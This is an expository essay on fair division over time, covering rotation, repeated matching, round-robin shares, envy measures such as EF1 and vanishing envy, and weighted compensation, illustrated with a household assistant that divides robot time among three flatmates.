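People may care about the rhythm of their turns even when all slots are worth the same. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) defines perfect alternation as a sequence in which each of n people wins exactly once in every n consecutive rounds. The winners therefore repeat in a fixed order, as in strict rotation, and each person waits exactly n − 1 rounds between wins. ABABABAB meets this standard. Both people also win four times in ABBAABBA, which is fairer when slots lose value, but that order fails the standard because each person sometimes wins twice in a row and then waits two rounds.

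One way to measure the distance from perfect alternation is to slide a window of n rounds along the sequence and count how many people win exactly once in it. In ABBAABBA, four of the seven two-round windows contain one win for each person, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed a faster alternative that averages two scores for each person. The first compares the person's number of wins with the fair number, and the second compares their average wait with n − 1, dividing the smaller figure by the larger. ABBAABBA scores 0.89 by this measure.

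The faster measure has a serious weakness for a household because it averages each person's waits, which can hide a very long one. If Ana wins the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Ben wins the last 500, Ana has 499 waits of zero and one of 500, so her average wait is exactly 1. Ben's average is the same, so the sequence gets a perfect score. Under the window measure, the same sequence scores almost zero. The window measure takes longer to compute, but the extra time hardly matters for three people.

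In the experiments, between two and ten programs repeatedly competed for one prize. A program that reached it alone got 100 points. If some of them tied, each of those got a smaller reward, and if all arrived together, none got anything. Each program learned separately by trial and error and could communicate only by moving. With two learners, one ended up with a monopoly. With three, rewards looked fairly equal, with the average total at 92 per cent of the highest. But on a version of the window measure that also penalises ties, the learners scored 0.13, while programs that moved at random scored 0.36. The learners also collected only 52 per cent of the available reward, compared with 87 per cent for random movement, so both wasted rounds and irregular turns lowered their score.

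Papadopoulos and colleagues tested only one simple learning method, and better methods might learn to rotate. Their results still show that totals can be equal even when turn-taking is disorderly, and that separate programs may not learn to take turns on their own. A shared assistant avoids this problem because it can set the order.

### Rotating several services at once

A group often has several things to share at once. In repeated matching, each of n people gets exactly one of n services in every round. If the robot spends an hour each day on cooking, an hour on cleaning and an hour on ironing, the assistant can rotate three flatmates through these services so that each gets every service once in three days.

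With more people, the order in which they take turns matters. Suppose six people agree on a ranking of six services, and each day everyone moves one place down while the last person moves to the top. The fifth person then gets the two worst services on the first two days. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* proposes a stricter standard. After t days, everyone should have had at least one service from the top 1/t of the list, at least two from the top 2/t, and so on, with the number of services in each portion rounded up. The paper gives suitable schedules for up to eleven people and proves that none exist for more than 108. It is always possible to meet the weaker requirement of at least one service from the top 1/t.

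Rotation also ignores differences in taste. Suppose Ana most wants cooking, Ben cleaning and Chloe ironing, and each values their favourite service at 3 and the other two at 1 each. If they keep their favourites for three days, each gets 9. If they rotate, each gets 5. But rotation can be better when a service loses value with repetition. If a favourite is worth 3 the first time, 1 the second and nothing the third, each person gets 4 by keeping their favourite and still gets 5 by rotating.

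*Repeatedly Matching Items to Agents Fairly and Efficiently* (Caragiannis and Narang, 2022) studies services whose value depends on how often a person has already had them. With up to four people and no services that anyone dislikes, there is always a schedule in which removing one use of one service from the envied person's share would end any envy. For three people, the assistant first gives everyone every service equally often. If one round is left over, the flatmates choose in the order ABC. If two are left over, they choose in the order ABC and then CBA, as in the snake.

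A computer can quickly find the schedule with the highest total value if repetition only lowers values or only raises them. No known method stays fast as the problem grows if repetition can do both, as when a research group first has to learn to use a machine and later runs out of experiments. The same is true of finding a schedule that limits envy and keeps the total close to the maximum, even when repetition doesn't change the values. For a small problem, such as three flatmates planning a week, a computer can compare the possible schedules.

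The size of the household does not remove another conflict. Lim, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Fairness in Repeated Matching*, judged schedules by the total of the worst-off person and gave an example with three people and three services, here with the flatmates' names:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 | Service 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 | 1 |

After one round, the lowest total can be at most 2, which requires giving Ben service 3. He can then have at most 5 after two rounds. All three could have 6 after two rounds if the assistant gave Ana, Ben and Chloe services 1, 2 and 3 in one round and 3, 1 and 2 in the other, but whichever round came first would leave someone with only 1 point. The household therefore cannot have the best possible lowest total at both checks. This conflict never arises with two people. For larger groups, Lim and colleagues found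 a method that keeps the lowest total within a fixed distance of the best possible at every check, however many rounds there are.

*Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) points out that this work on repeated matching assumes the planner knows everyone's preferences for all rounds in advance. An assistant that must decide each round without knowing future preferences can still rotate the services, but it cannot compute these schedules.

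### Taking turns at shared decisions

People can also take turns making shared decisions. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) uses this idea to define the round-robin share, a minimum that each person can reasonably demand. All the decisions are known at the start, and people take turns settling one open decision of their choice. The round-robin share is what a person could secure by going last, if every decision made by the others were worth nothing to that person.

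To calculate it for n people, list the decisions in order of how much the person would gain from getting his or her way, largest first. Then add up every nth number:

round-robin share = v(n) + v(2n) + v(3n) + …

Suppose six decisions are worth 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1 to Chloe. Before her first turn, Ana and Ben may settle the two that matter most to her, which leaves her the one worth 6. Before her second, they may settle the next two, which leaves her the one worth 1. Her round-robin share is 6 + 1 = 7, and taking turns guarantees her at least this much. But the guarantee is weak for someone who cares mainly about one decision. If three decisions are worth 10, 0 and 0 to Chloe, her round-robin share is zero.

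Taking turns can also leave everybody worse off than a compromise would. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people face two decisions. Each decision has an extreme option, worth 1 to one person and nothing to the other, and a compromise worth 2/3 to both. If they take turns choosing their favourites, each gets a total of 1, compared with 4/3 if they compromise both times. Ana and Chloe would be in this position if both quite liked crime documentaries but always used their turns to choose a thriller or a nature film.

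The assistant can remedy this by treating each person's round-robin share as a minimum and looking for a better outcome. Conitzer and colleagues proved that leximin achieves this if the assistant first rescales everyone's utilities so that each round-robin share equals 1. Taking turns gives everyone at least 1, so the leximin outcome must too. No alternative can improve on that outcome for one person without hurting another. Maximising Nash welfare also ensures this, but it guarantees each of n people only 1/n of their round-robin share.

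### Unequal stakes

The main objection to rotation is that one person's turn often comes when another person has the greater need. Suppose that each evening either Ana or Ben, at random, has a need worth 10 while the other has a need worth 1. Alternation serves the greater need only half the time, so it yields (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 per evening on average. Always serving the greater need yields 10. In the long run, both rules give Ana and Ben half the evenings each, but each person gains an average of 2.75 per evening under alternation and 5 when the greater need is always served.

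Chance makes the second rule less even over short periods, but this is a minor drawback. Over 100 evenings, each person has about a 96 per cent chance of getting between 40 and 60 turns. Somebody who gets only 40 still gains 400 points, compared with an average of 275 from 50 turns under alternation.

A person who consistently gets fewer turns would not necessarily be better off with alternation. Suppose Ben has the greater need on one evening in five. Serving the greater need gives him a fifth of the evenings and an average of 2 points per evening. Alternation gives him half the evenings but an average of only 1.4 points, because most of his turns come when he has little use for them. He would do better under alternation only if he had the greater need on fewer than one evening in eleven. He may still object that Ana gets four times as many evenings as he does, especially if he doubts that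 her needs are so urgent.

That doubt is the best argument for rotation. To serve the greater need, the assistant must know whose it is, and if it asks, both people have a reason to say 10 every evening. It then has to guess, which brings the average back to 5.5 and means neither person knows whose turn is next. Rotation needs no reports about urgency, and anyone can check it against a calendar. Brandl and Mackenzie note that rotation also gives people no reason to misstate their preferences, and that it can assign each slot without asking what later slots are worth to them. They add that, even for two people, no method with either of these advantages can guarantee exactly proportional shares.

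Rotation therefore suits services whose value changes little from one evening to the next, and households where people distrust each other's claims. Where needs vary more, people can recover some of the loss by trading turns. Suppose it is Ana's evening, and the service is worth 1 to her and 10 to Ben. She can give him her turn in return for one of his when their needs are reversed. Both gain, as long as Ben keeps his promise. Token budgets let people save turns for urgent evenings, so they can make such trades without relying on promises.

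## Keeping envy small as requests arrive

Rotation gives everyone the same number of turns, even if some turns come when people have no use for them. Envy is a standard that takes people's wishes into account. Ana envies Ben if she values his share more than her own, and the size of her envy is the difference:

envy(Ana, Ben) = Ana's value for Ben's share − Ana's value for her own share,

or zero if that number is negative.

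Both terms are Ana's own valuations, so nobody has to decide whether a point for Ana equals a point for Ben. If she tripled all her numbers, she would still envy the same people, but maximin and the sum of utilities could favour a different plan.

When two people want a single evening of the robot's time, one of them will envy the other. A common compromise is envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), which allows one person to envy another as long as removing one item from the other's share would end the envy. Suppose Ana values Ben's three evenings at 5, 2 and 1, and her own evenings at 4 in total. She envies him by 4 points, but without the evening she values most, his share would be worth only 3 to her, so EF1 holds. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that this can be a weak guarantee, since the removed item may be a house or an expensive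 car.

EF1 is easy to achieve when all the items are available at the start, because people can take turns picking their favourite of those that remain. If Ana picks before Ben in every round, she never envies him. Ben may envy her, but only because of her first pick, since each of his picks comes before her next one. An assistant that decides as requests arrive cannot use this method, because people cannot pick evenings that nobody knows about yet.

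### Three evenings that defeat EF1

Suppose Ana and Ben value three evenings as follows, and the assistant learns each column only when that evening comes.

| | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | ¼ | 1 |

Suppose the assistant gives evening 1 to Ana. It must then give evening 2 to Ben, because if Ana had both, Ben would have nothing, while her share would still be worth ¼ to him without its better evening, and there might be no third evening to correct this. On evening 3, neither choice works. If Ana gets it, Ben has ¼, and Ana's share without one evening is worth 1 to him. If Ben gets it, Ana has 1, and Ben's share without one evening is worth 4 to her.

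The person who misses out has only a quarter of what EF1 requires. If the values were 100 and 1/100 instead of 4 and ¼, that person would have only a hundredth. If Ben had received evening 1, the same values with the names swapped would have caused the same problem. So if later requests can depend on earlier decisions, no fixed rule that decides each request as it arrives can guarantee EF1, or even a set fraction of it.

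### Coin flips

A more modest aim is to let envy grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues introduced this aim in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (2018). Let Envy(T) be the largest envy between any two people after T rounds. A rule has vanishing envy if Envy(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. The paper puts everyone's value for a single item on a scale from 0 to 1 so that the size of Ana's envy can be compared with Chloe's. Checking only whether Ana envies Ben would not require a common scale.

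The simplest rule with vanishing envy is to toss a coin every time. Suppose each evening is worth 1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Each toss moves the difference between their counts up or down by 1, and after T tosses the difference is typically about √T. That is 10 after 100 evenings, as when one person gets 55 and the other 45, and 100 after 10,000 evenings. The total envy has grown tenfold, but the envy per evening has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

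With n people, the gap between Ana and Ben changes only when one of them gets the service. This happens in 2/n of the rounds, so the gap is typically about √(2T/n). The largest gap among all pairs is somewhat bigger. Benadè and colleagues proved that expected Envy(T) is at most a constant times √(T log T / n). This holds even against an adversary, an imagined opponent who tries to maximise envy and sees every earlier decision before choosing how much the next item is worth to each person. When items are allocated at random, the adversary can do no better than to make every item worth 1 to everyone, so seeing earlier decisions doesn't help.

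It matters that the assistant tosses a new coin each time instead of drawing once at the start. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) gives the example of a rule that picks one person at random at the start and gives that person everything. Everyone has the same expected share before the draw, so nobody has reason to envy anyone, but afterwards the others have nothing.

### Replacing the coin with a penalty

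Flipping a coin to decide who gets dinner cooked is much better than two obvious alternatives, although people may dislike it, particularly when the assistant knows who is behind. One alternative is to serve whoever values the evening most. If Ana values every evening at 1 and Ben values each at ½, Ana is served every time, and Ben's envy after T evenings is T/2.

Always serving the most envious person sounds safer. Benadè and colleagues gave a counterexample, which the table follows with 0.1 as the low value.

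| Evening | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Who gets it | Ana's envy afterwards | Ben's envy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ana | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | Ben | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | Ana | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | Ben | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | Ana | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1 | Ben | 2.3 | 2.2 |

From evening 2 onward, the more envious person always gets an evening that the other person wanted far more. Both people's envy rises by 0.9 every two evenings and reaches about 45 after 100 evenings. They would both be better off if they swapped all the evenings they had received.

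The rule that works depends on how a decision changes everybody's envy. For each ordered pair of people i and j, let D(i, j) be i's value for j's share minus i's value for i's own share. This number is negative when i values their own share more. The assistant gives each pair a penalty of e^(s·D(i, j)), where s is a small positive number that depends on n and T. It then serves the person for whom the resulting sum of penalties would be smallest. Because the penalty is exponential, one large envy adds much more to the sum than several small ones.

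For two people and 100 evenings, s is about 0.17. On evening 3 of the table, giving the evening to Ana would bring the sum to 2.33, because Ben's envy would jump to 1.4. Giving it to Ben would bring the sum to 2.01, because Ana's envy would rise only to 0.6 and Ben would no longer envy her. Ben therefore gets the evening, although Ana is slightly more envious.

The proof compares this rule with choosing the recipient at random. With random choice, the expected sum of penalties grows by at most a known factor in each round. The best choice is at least as good as the average choice, so the actual sum cannot grow faster than that. A pair with very high envy would by itself have a penalty above the resulting limit, so no such pair can exist at the end. This guarantees that Envy(T) never exceeds 10·√(T ln n / n), provided that T is at least n ln n. For two people, the bound is 59 after 100 evenings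 and 589 after 10,000. It is weak for a single season, since envy cannot exceed 100 points after 100 evenings.

### An adversary who reacts

Benadè and colleagues also proved that no rule can do much better than √T against an adversary who sees each decision before choosing the next values. In their construction for two people, the next evening is worth 1 to both Ana and Ben when they have had equally many evenings. When one of them is ahead, the next evening is still worth 1 to that person but less to the other, and its value to the other falls as the gap grows. Suppose the person behind values the next evening at √(d+1) − √d when the gap is d evenings. For gaps of one to four, that is 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 and 0.24.

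If the assistant alternates, Ben's envy rises by 1 each time Ana gets an evening and falls by only 0.41 each time he gets one, so it grows by 0.59 every two evenings, in proportion to T. If the assistant instead lets Ana get four evenings ahead and then alternates, so that the gap moves between three and four, Ben's envy grows by only 0.03 every two evenings. But giving Ana that lead has already raised his envy by 1 + 0.41 + 0.32 + 0.27 = 2. A wider gap slows the growth during alternation but adds more envy before alternation begins. For any p below ½, the adversary can choose the values so that even the best compromise leaves envy of at least a constant times T^p.

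Flatmates don't arrange their needs to maximise envy. In this construction, the person who has fallen behind also cares less and less about the next evening, whereas undone laundry usually becomes more urgent. The model fits better where past decisions shape later requests. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* gives the example of feedback loops in recommendation.

### What weaker adversaries allow

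Low envy is of little use if everyone gets services they hardly want. Zeng and Psomas ask in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (2019) how much efficiency is compatible with low envy under five assumptions about where people's values come from. They measure efficiency by how far everyone's utility could rise at once. For example, an outcome has efficiency 1/3 if no other outcome would more than triple everyone's utility. Full efficiency means Pareto optimality.

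| Where the values come from | Lowest envy | Efficiency possible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's values vary at random in the same way | EF1, or almost certainly none | Full |
| Each person's values vary at random in their own way | EF1, or almost certainly none | Full |
| Values vary at random but people's values are linked, for example by the weather | EF1, or almost certainly none | Full |
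| An adversary who knows the rule fixes the whole sequence in advance | Vanishing | 1/n |
| An adversary reacts to each decision | Vanishing | 1/n |

In the first three rows, "almost certainly" means that the probability approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. The values may differ between people within a round, but each round's values are a fresh draw from the same distribution.

If everyone's values vary in the same way, the assistant can serve whoever values the evening most, and everyone will get about the same number of evenings. This fails when one person's values are always higher. The assistant could instead serve whoever values tonight most compared with their own usual evenings, but this can be wasteful. If Ben values every evening at nearly ½ while Ana's values range from 0 to 1, he cares mainly about how many evenings he gets. Both could gain if he gave her one evening that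 she values highly in return for several that she hardly wants.

Zeng and Psomas's method avoids this waste. The assistant lists the types of evening and how often each occurs, finds the division of the types that maximises Nash welfare, and follows it as evenings arrive. Suppose half of all evenings are dry and half are wet. Ana, who hangs her washing outside, values a dry evening at 1 and a wet one at 0.2. Ben values a dry evening at 0.5 and a wet one at 0.8. The best division gives Ana the dry evenings and Ben the wet ones, and each prefers their own share. Over 100 evenings, Ben would envy Ana only if at least 62 were dry, and the probability of that is about 1 per cent. When people have the same tastes, the full method treats them as a group and serves the member who has received least.

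The assistant has to know the types and their frequencies, and the series has to be long. *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the assistant needs neither the frequencies nor such a long series if everyone's values come from the same source and only envy matters. The assistant gives each item to whoever values it most until near the end, then uses the last rounds, on the order of √T log T of them, to repair the envy that has built up. With high probability, the remaining envy is no more than a small constant. The assistant still needs to know when the series will end.

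In the last two rows of the table, no method is more efficient than coin flips. *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a sequence that has one phase per person. Suppose there are 90 evenings. Ana has exams during the first 30 and values each of those evenings at 1 point, while Ben and Chloe value each at 0.1. In the next 30, Ben is the one who values each evening at 1, and in the last 30 it is Chloe. If each person got the 30 evenings they value most, all three would have 30 points and nobody would envy anyone else.

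But after the first thirty evenings, Ben and Chloe would each envy Ana by 3 points, and their envy would grow in proportion to the length of the series. The assistant does not know that Ben's and Chloe's phases are coming, and all later evenings might be worthless, so it has to split every phase almost equally to keep envy small. Each person then gets ten evenings worth 1 and twenty worth 0.1, or 12 points instead of 30. As the low value shrinks toward zero, the total approaches 10, a third of what was possible. The assistant could avoid most of this loss if it had a household calendar with everyone's exam dates.

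### A sequence fixed in advance

An adversary who fixes the sequence in advance may know the assistant's rule but not the outcomes of its random choices. This restriction doesn't change what the assistant can achieve on efficiency, but it lets the assistant keep envy much lower. Halpern and colleagues proved that the assistant can, with high probability, keep envy to a constant times √(log T), and showed that hardly any improvement on this rate is possible. Leaving out the constants, √T is 10 for a hundred rounds and 1,000 for a million, while √(log T) is 2.1 and 3.7.

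The result relies on a link with online vector balancing, a mathematical problem Joel Spencer introduced in the 1970s. Giving an evening to Ana lowers her envy of Ben by her value for it and raises his envy of her by his value. Giving it to Ben does the opposite. The assistant is therefore choosing a plus or a minus sign for a pair of numbers, and it tries to keep the running sum of the pairs close to zero. In 2024, Kulkarni and colleagues settled the best rate for two signs, and Halpern and colleagues extended the result to any number of people. Each choice takes earlier ones into account, so imbalances do not pile up as they would with independent coin flips. The proof works through a vast tree of possible sequences, so it shows what is achievable more than it provides a rule that a household could run.

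Envy that is small in this sense may still be large for a particular person. Suppose Chloe asks for the robot so rarely that all its time over 10,000 evenings is worth only 5 points to her. If she gets nothing and Ben gets everything she wanted, her envy is 5, which looks negligible next to 10,000. This envy would still matter under EF1, because EF1 compares Chloe's share with what she wanted.

Proportionality up to k items (PROPk) does the same with a weaker requirement. Each person must reach their fair share, one nth of what everything is worth to them, once we add the k items they would most like from other people's shares. With ten equal evenings and three flatmates, the fair share is 3⅓ evenings. If Chloe has had three, PROP1 is satisfied for her, because one more would give her four. If she has had two, one more would give her only three, so PROP2 is satisfied but PROP1 is not.

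PROP1 is weaker than EF1, but it also cannot be guaranteed against an adversary who reacts to the assistant's choices. *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (Neoh and Teh, September 2026) proves that no online rule can guarantee PROPk against such an adversary for any k, or even any fixed fraction of the fair share that PROPk refers to. This remains true if the assistant knows how many items will come and no item interests more than two people. In the proof, the adversary tracks how much slack each of two people has before the guarantee fails. It repeatedly lowers one person's slack while returning the other's to a set range. Once both have little left, the adversary presents an item they both want, and the guarantee fails for whoever doesn't get it.

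Making random choices does not make such a guarantee possible. *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (2025) explains that if the assistant tossed all its coins beforehand and wrote down the results, it would be following a deterministic rule. A randomised rule that always met the guarantee would therefore yield a deterministic rule that also met it, and no such deterministic rule exists.

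A little information about the future does help. Neoh and Teh found a rule that secures 19/30 of PROP1, about 63 per cent, if the assistant knows in advance how much each person's most valued item will be worth to them. The rule needs no other forecast, not even of the number of items.

Another option is to accept a small chance of failure against an adversary who fixes the sequence in advance. With coin flips, the fraction of PROP1 that the assistant can guarantee shrinks as the group grows. Chen and Long's rule, the Ordered Scale Quota, guarantees about 0.38 of PROP1 for large groups, with a failure probability that falls as the group grows. The rule offers each item to people in a fixed order. Each person has a separate counter for each range of value and accepts exactly one in every k items that reach that counter. Someone who has just missed several valuable items will therefore get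 one soon if more reach the counter, whereas coin flips could pass over the same person indefinitely.

*Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* describes another rule, Deficit Allocation, which favours people who have received little relative to their shares. Its guarantee weakens extremely slowly as the group grows or the permitted failure probability falls, so it is the better choice when failure must be very rare. Neither result gives three flatmates a figure they can rely on, because the 0.38 applies only to sufficiently large groups and the guarantee for Deficit Allocation holds only up to a constant factor.

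EF1 remains harder to guarantee. Chen and Long showed that no randomised rule for n people can promise any positive fraction of EF1 with probability above (n+1)/(2n), which is 75 per cent for two people and 67 per cent for three. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* proves that, for large groups, the probability can fall exponentially with the number of people.

These obstacles come from differences in how much people want things. If each person either wants a service or doesn't, and all wanted services count equally, a simple rule achieves EF1. *Online Fair Division* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2020) calls this rule Balanced Like. Among the people who want a service, it picks one of those who have received the fewest so far. Suppose Ana envies Ben. Just before Ben last received a service that Ana also wanted, he had no more services than she did. Without that service, then, his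 share contains no more services she wants than hers does. When evenings are all much alike, an assistant could use this rule and avoid the harder mathematics.

### When the schedule is known

Much of what a household divides is predictable. If the assistant knows all the coming services and how much each person values them, it can divide them as if all were available from the start and achieve EF1 at the end, but it may still leave someone badly behind for months before then. In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for EF1 after every round, which they call temporal EF1.

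With two people, planning ahead can always keep envy small. In the three-evening example where the online assistant failed, the planner's first draft gives Ana evening 1 and Ben evening 2. Each would prefer the other's evening, so the planner swaps them before either takes place. Neither person then envies the other, and evening 3 can go to either. In general, the planner assigns each new service to someone the other person does not envy. If each comes to prefer what the other has been assigned since they were last free of envy, the planner swaps those parts of the draft. Elkind and colleagues adapted this method to chores.

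For larger groups, Elkind and colleagues found that temporal EF1 is always possible in some special cases, such as when there are only two types of service, but not in general. They cite a counterexample from the 2019 study *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past*, in which three people share 23 items and EF1 fails at some point however the planner allocates them. They also proved that deciding whether a suitable schedule exists is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Small cases can still be checked in full, since three flatmates with ten evenings have only 59,049 possible schedules.

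Requiring fairness after every round can also be wasteful, even with two people. Suppose the first four evenings are each worth 2 points to Ana and 1 to Ben, and the next four are each worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. If each person took the four they prefer, both would get 8 points, and neither would envy the other at the end. But EF1 would fail after the second evening, when Ana had both and Ben had none. To satisfy EF1 after the fourth evening, each person must have had two. If Ben then took all four later evenings, Ana would have 4 points, and she would value his share at 6 even without the evening she likes most. She must therefore get at least one later evening, although both would gain if she traded it for one of Ben's early ones. If they split each set of four equally, each gets 6 points instead of 8.

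Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, replace the strict requirement with a quantity to minimise. They measure the largest envy between any two people after every round and add up these amounts over the whole series. The total is large if envy is severe or lasts a long time, but a brief imbalance adds little.

In an example based on theirs, two people agree on how much each evening is worth. The first 22 evenings are ordinary and worth 4.5 each, and the 23rd is worth 100, perhaps because someone is moving a piano.

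| Plan | Envy at the end | Sum of envy over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary evenings to Ana, the last one to Ben | 1 | 1,139.5 |
| Ordinary evenings alternate, the last one to either | 100 | 149.5 |

The plan with the smallest envy at the end leaves Ben with nothing for 22 evenings. Alternating avoids that, but one person finishes 100 points ahead. The sum counts this gap only once, because the series stops there. If the people keep living together, the gap will last much longer, so a household should extend the series or give the final gap more weight. Goldberg and colleagues also note that their measure records only the worst case in each round, so it does not spread envy evenly among people.

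Minimising the sum is also hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a sum within any fixed factor of the minimum, even if everyone values the items identically. The problem becomes easier if the planner can choose the order of the items, as a food bank can with pallets in storage. A simple greedy method then stays within 1.5 times the minimum for two or three people with identical values.

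### Holding items back and reassigning them

In *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers*, Amanatidis, Giaconi and colleagues (2026) proved that an assistant that must assign each item on arrival may be unable to maintain EF1 after every round, even if it can see almost all the coming items. Letting it hold a few items back in a buffer helps much more than seeing ahead. If each of n people uses at most k different values, a buffer for (n−1)k items makes EF1 possible at every step, however long the series. For three flatmates who rate everything as low, medium or high, a buffer for six items would be enough.

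The case of two people shows why. When the buffer holds k items and another arrives, Ana has only k possible values for k + 1 items, so she must value at least two of them equally. The assistant gives Ben whichever of those two he prefers and gives Ana the other. This pair causes no envy, and the buffer has room again. For larger groups, Amanatidis and colleagues use a more general argument to find sets of items that the assistant can hand out without causing envy.

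An item may sit in the buffer for a very long time. That is acceptable for concert tickets or a chore without a deadline, but nobody can store tonight's hour of robot time. The assistant can instead decide less often, for instance by planning all of next week's hours on Sunday. Benadè and colleagues (2018) show that if items arrive in batches of m, the assistant can keep envy to at most a constant times √(T log n / m), so larger batches lower the limit.

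The assistant might also revise past decisions. Envy-cycle elimination, described in a survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, does this to keep EF1 after every item. Each new item goes to someone nobody envies. If there is no such person, there must be a circle of people who each envy the next. Each of them then takes the next person's share, and these exchanges continue until there is someone nobody envies.

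According to Aleksandrov and Walsh, to guarantee EF1, an assistant that doesn't know the future must, in the worst case, reassign a number of items proportional to the length of the series, even for two people. With three or more, this is true even if the assistant knows the future. So reversing a few decisions may repair a particular injustice, but it doesn't guarantee EF1 in general. Reassignment also works only for things that last, such as a parking space or a shelf in the fridge, and not for a dinner Ben has already eaten.

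### Where envy gives no guidance

Envy is useless as a standard for shared decisions, because nobody has a separate share to envy. Even after twelve thrillers, Chloe's envy is zero. Proportionality works better because it is based on the most she could have received. Twelve documentaries would have been worth 12 points to her, so her one-third share is 4 points, but she has received none.

Freedom from envy also doesn't prevent waste. A robot that stands idle every evening serves everyone equally badly. Aleksandrov and Walsh give a less extreme case with two people and two items. The first item is worth 1 point to Ana and 2 to Ben, and the second 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. If the assistant doesn't know what comes next, it has to toss a coin for each item to ensure that neither person envies the other in expectation. Each person can then expect 1.5 points, but would have 2 if both got the item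 they preferred. Neither arrangement involves envy in expectation, so avoiding envy is no reason to choose the better one.

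## Giving more weight to those who lost before

All three flatmates watched the same film, so Chloe has no one to envy, but the assistant can still make up for the evenings when she lost out. It multiplies each person's preferences by a weight, which is higher for people who have done worse so far, and picks the option with the highest weighted score. How much the weights should change with past results depends on which measure of group welfare the household wants to improve.

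### Deriving the weights

Let W be a welfare function of everyone's running totals U(1), …, U(n). Suppose an option would give person i a gain of v(i) tonight. If tonight's gains are small compared with the totals, the option raises W by about

w(1)·v(1) + w(2)·v(2) + … + w(n)·v(n), where w(i) = ∂W/∂U(i).

The weight w(i) is the slope of W with respect to person i's total, or how much W rises for each extra point person i gets. To raise W as much as possible tonight, the assistant picks the option with the largest weighted sum. The table gives the weights for three welfare functions when Ana and Ben have 4 points each and Chloe has 2.

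| Welfare function | Slope in person i's total | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Nash welfare | W/U(i) | 8, 8, 16 |
| Maximin | 1 for the worst-off person, 0 for everyone else | 0, 0, 1 |

All three weights in the Nash row contain the factor W, which is 32. Dropping it doesn't change which option wins, so the weights become 1/U(i), or ¼, ¼ and ½. An extra point is a 25 per cent gain for Ana and a 50 per cent gain for Chloe, and the assistant picks the option with the largest sum of percentage gains. Maximin has no single slope when several people tie for last place, because helping only one of them doesn't raise the lowest total. The assistant then needs an extra rule, such as leximin.

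A household can also compromise between these rules by weighting each person by 1/U(i)^p. With p = 0 everyone counts equally, p = 1 gives the Nash weights, and a very large p comes close to maximin. Suppose two people always want thrillers and one always wants documentaries. The numbers of thrillers (T) and documentaries (D) then settle where 2/T^p = 1/D^p, so documentaries make up 20 per cent of the films for p = ½, 33 per cent for p = 1, 41 per cent for p = 2 and 48 per cent for p = 10.

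The slope only approximates the change in Nash welfare, so using it can lead the assistant to choose the wrong option while totals are small. Freeman, Conitzer and Zahedi (2017), in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, give an example with two people whose totals are 1 and 3. One option would add 2 and 3 points, and the other would add 3 and 1. The first option has higher Nash welfare, because its product is 3 × 6 = 18 and the second's is 4 × 4 = 16. But with weights of 1 and 1/3, the first option scores 3 and the second scores 3.33, so the assistant would choose the second. The weighted sum leaves out the product of the two people's gains, which matters less as their totals grow.

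The weight 1/U(i) is also undefined for someone with a total of zero. Freeman and colleagues give such people priority over everyone else. A simpler solution is to start everyone with a small positive balance. If that balance is 1 and each win counts as one point, the weight is 1/(1+s), where s is the number of past wins. A larger starting balance delays compensation. With a balance of 10, Chloe would have to watch ten thrillers before a documentary tied with a thriller.

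Freeman and colleagues tested both versions on records from twelve computer programs competing for extra electrical power. In each of 497 rounds, two programs could get it, and a program's utility was the number of tasks it completed. Choosing the highest product directly and using the weights both achieved about 80 per cent of the Nash welfare possible with full knowledge of the future. In shorter series, the direct method did slightly better.

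### Six film nights

Suppose Ana and Ben want a thriller every evening and Chloe wants a documentary. The table shows how the weights 1/(1+s) change over time if ties go to the thriller.

| Evening | Ana's and Ben's weight, each | Chloe's weight | Thriller's score | Documentary's score | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Thriller |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Thriller, after a tie |
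| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | Documentary |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Thriller |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Thriller, after a tie |
| 6 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | Documentary |

The result is four thrillers and two documentaries. If ties go to the documentary, the order becomes thriller, documentary, thriller, thriller, documentary, thriller, and the result is still 4 to 2. If the series stops after a multiple of three evenings, the tie rule affects only when Chloe gets her films. If it stops after five, the result is 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, depending on the tie rule.

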